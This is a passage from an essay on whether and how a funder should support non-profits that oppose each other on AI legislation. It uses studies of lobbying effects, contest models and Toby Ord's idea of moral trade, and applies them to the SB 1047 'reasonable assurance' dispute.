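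Money can matter even when it is only weakly linked to success. Two well-funded campaigns can cancel each other out, but either might have lost if it had stopped spending. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) also contrasted the 98-issue study with work by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who found that the positions of the leading interest groups helped predict policy. Both findings can hold if total spending cancels out while a few top groups still have influence. A foundation grant is unlikely to lift a small AI non-profit into that top tier.

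In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2016) examined all the federal energy legislation of one two-year Congress and found that lobbying spending had a statistically significant but very small effect on whether a policy became law. Kang's slides for the research, *Lobbying for Power*, give an average change of 0.05 percentage points, which is small partly because competing interests offset each other. Major energy firms still earned an estimated return of more than 130% on their lobbying. A tiny change in probability can justify the spending when the stakes are high. For example, raising the chance of a policy worth $1 billion by 0.05 percentage points is worth $500,000. The same reasoning applies to a funder that expects a clause to help prevent a catastrophe, so its choice of grantees can matter even when the effects of lobbying are small.

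Lobbying apparently had a much larger effect on the Waxman–Markey bill, a climate bill that failed in Congress in 2010. *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), reports an estimate that lobbying cut the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%. The researchers used share prices to judge which companies the bill would help or hurt. The companies expected to gain spent more in total, but those expected to lose lobbied more effectively. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that extra spending achieved less and less on both sides.

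If those estimates are right, equal grants to both sides would probably have hurt the climate bill. In Tullock's model, the grants would have reduced the supporters' relative lead in spending. In the difference model, the opponents would have used the money more effectively.

None of these studies covered non-profits arguing about AI, and the influence of such groups may depend more on expertise than on money. The evidence suggests that a grant to one of them will usually change a bill's chance of passing only slightly, but it does not justify assuming that equal grants to opposing groups have no net effect.

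### What a funder gains from opposing grantees

Opponents may find errors that supporters miss, as critics of SB 1047's shutdown clause did. A funder that funds only a bill's supporters is less likely to hear about such errors in time to fix them.

Public disagreement also makes grantees more believable when they agree, because it is harder to dismiss them as repeating their donor's views. This helps only if legislators know who funds the grantees.

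A funder can also see the grants as insurance against being wrong about which danger matters most. If new evidence shows that open models are more dangerous than it believed, or that a few companies have become too powerful, the funder can respond through people it already supports who understand the problem. The grants do not protect against a bad bill, however, because only one version can become law, and funding campaigns on both sides will not make a bad version harmless.

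### What the conflict costs

The direct waste is probably small. Suppose a funder gives two groups $250,000 each for general support, and each group spends a twentieth of its grant fighting the other over one clause. At most $25,000 of the funder's $500,000 can cancel out. The rest pays for work that the other group may not oppose. The waste would be much larger if the funder paid for two opposing lobbying campaigns on the same bill.

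Conflict can also confuse legislators. A legislator who hears two safety groups contradict each other may conclude that the experts know too little to justify a new law, or may follow whichever advice is more convenient. Both reactions tend to leave existing law in place, which helps the side that wants no new rules. The confusion is worse if the groups disagree about a single clause but talk as if they disagreed about whether AI is dangerous.

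Lost trust may do more harm than either, because it can outlast the bill. Groups in a coalition share drafts and tactics, but they may stop if they learn that their funder also pays an opponent who might hear of them. Groups that oppose each other on one bill are often allies on a later one. Mozilla and Encode disagreed about SB 1047 in 2024, but in 2025 both opposed attempts in Congress to override state AI laws. A bitter fight over one bill makes such cooperation harder.

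Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) considered similar side effects of funding charities that oppose each other. Ord thought their arguments might educate the public and make regulation more nuanced, but might also make politics more partisan. He expected these effects to be small compared with what each donor hoped to achieve. It is less clear that they would be small for AI laws, where much of the dispute is about drafting and a better clause may be worth more than a victory for either side.

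### What can the funder do?

The simplest response is for the funder to keep supporting both groups and take no position on the bill. This respects their independence and costs nothing extra, but it is not neutral, because the groups can spend general support on the dispute. If Tullock's model is right, that money will help the poorer side. Withholding grants until the dispute ends would not be neutral either, since a small group may depend on the grants more than its opponent does.

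A funder with a firm opinion could support only one side. In the table, giving all 4 to the supporters raises the bill's chance of passing to 50% in both models, compared with 30% or 17% when the funder splits the money. But a funder with opposing grantees usually lacks such confidence. If it is 60% sure that a bill will do good, and expects equally great harm if it is wrong, it should value the bill's passage at only a fifth of what a funder that was certain would (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2). Taking sides would also teach its other grantees that disagreement can lose them funding.

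A funder may do better to pay for work on an amendment that both groups can accept. A lawyer or engineer who works for neither could look for wording that removes one group's objection without giving up what the other wants. But the two groups might agree on a clause that protects the public less, because weakening a duty is often easier than designing a better one, and the people who would suffer from the weaker version may have no one at the meeting to represent them.

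Where the groups disagree about facts, the funder could pay for research on the disputed fact. Ideally, both groups would agree on the method beforehand and say what result would change their minds. Research cannot settle disputes about values. Even when the dispute is purely factual, waiting for evidence favours the side that opposes the bill, because existing law stays in force while the researchers work. That side therefore has a reason to keep asking for more studies.

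The last option is a trade. Ord describes two colleagues who each plan to give $1,000, one to a group that supports a gun-control bill and the other to a group that opposes it. Both also admire the charity Oxfam, and would rather send it the whole $2,000 than have their political donations offset each other. Ord calls such a deal **moral trade**, meaning trade that people's different moral views make possible.

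The deal can work even if each donor believes their own side campaigns better. Suppose each thinks their own group is twice as effective as the other. Each then sees the two political donations as equivalent to a $500 gift to their own side. They should accept the trade if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own group.

Ord's example fits the difference model, in which cutting equal sums from both sides doesn't change the bill's chance of passing. In Tullock's model, equal cuts hurt the weaker side. If supporters spend 3 units and opponents spend 7, and each side cuts 2, the bill's chance falls from 30% to 17%. The side with less money should therefore ask its opponent to cut more. Cutting both budgets by the same percentage would leave the bill's chance unchanged.

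Hirshleifer's comparison also suggests when a truce might hold. In Tullock's model, a truce in which neither side spends anything cannot last, because either side could then win for certain with a trivial sum. In the difference model, it can last if spending has a weak enough effect on the chance of winning. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, each side values victory at 100 and neither gains by breaking the truce, because the first unit spent would bring only about one unit of expected benefit. But if one side values victory at 400 and the other at 100, the first spends about 66 and the second spends nothing, which leaves it a 7% chance of winning.

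Trust is also a problem. Ord distinguishes trusting the other party to do what it promised from trusting that it would not have done so anyway. A shared funder can help with the first, because it sees both groups' accounts and could withhold money until both have acted. It cannot easily establish what a group would have done without the deal. jefftk points out in the blog post *Counterfactual Trust* that a donation to a compromise charity may only free the other donor's money for something else. If a group was going to pay for public education anyway, its promise to do so instead of lobbying gives the other side nothing.

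A trade between grantees is more troubling than one between colleagues because the funder has power over them. A small group may accept a deal because it fears losing its next grant, in which case the deal doesn't reflect what both sides want. The public may also lose criticism that nobody else would have provided. Ord acknowledges that a moral trade can make things worse by the standards of people outside it, though he expects this to be uncommon if people with many different views take part.

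### Trying the options on one clause of SB 1047

We can test these options on a real dispute, the one over the "reasonable assurance" standard in SB 1047. Our hypothetical funder, like Omidyar Network, has supported both EleutherAI and Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors. In August 2024, with about three weeks left in the legislative session, it reads the letter from EleutherAI, Mozilla and Hugging Face asking for a clearer definition of the standard. What follows is analysis, and no funder is known to have tried any of it.

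The funder could reasonably have stayed out. Both groups had already taken their positions, and writing letters took them little effort. The funder's silence would not have changed the balance much, though it would have left others to fix the unclear standard.

The case for backing one side looks weak. A funder worried mainly about concentrated power had reason to like both groups' work. With so little time left, extra money would mostly have paid for more lobbying, and Meta, Google and OpenAI could easily have spent more.

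If EleutherAI had offered to endorse CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, in exchange for a clearer standard, the sponsor would have gained almost nothing, because the August letter had already praised the cluster. To make a trade, EleutherAI would have had to offer something new, such as public support for compulsory tests before release, and its two co-signatories could still have objected.

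Research could have tested whether a developer can find out before release what other people will be able to do with modified copies, which is an important factual question behind the clause. A study could ask a developer to predict this from its own tests, then pay outside teams to modify the published model and compare the results with the prediction. Such a study would probably take months, so August was too late to start one that could affect the vote. A funder that started in February, when Senator Wiener introduced the bill, might have had results in time. Even late results could have helped the state agency that would have written the bill's detailed guidance.

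The funder's best use of money in August was probably to pay a lawyer and a few engineers to draft a standard naming the tests a developer should run before publishing a model's weights. The sponsor would have kept the duty to test, and EleutherAI would have known what that duty required. Legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" later that month without this help, so the funder could have claimed credit only for the list of tests, which the final bill still lacked.

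The list would have created a new problem, because a fixed set of tests can miss dangers that researchers discover later. The sponsor would probably have wanted a state agency to be able to add more, but EleutherAI and its allies already thought the bill gave an agency too much freedom. One possible compromise was to let the agency add tests only for unreleased models.

The type of funder would have mattered too, because the lobbying rules let a private foundation pay for the study but penalise it for earmarking money to promote the new wording.
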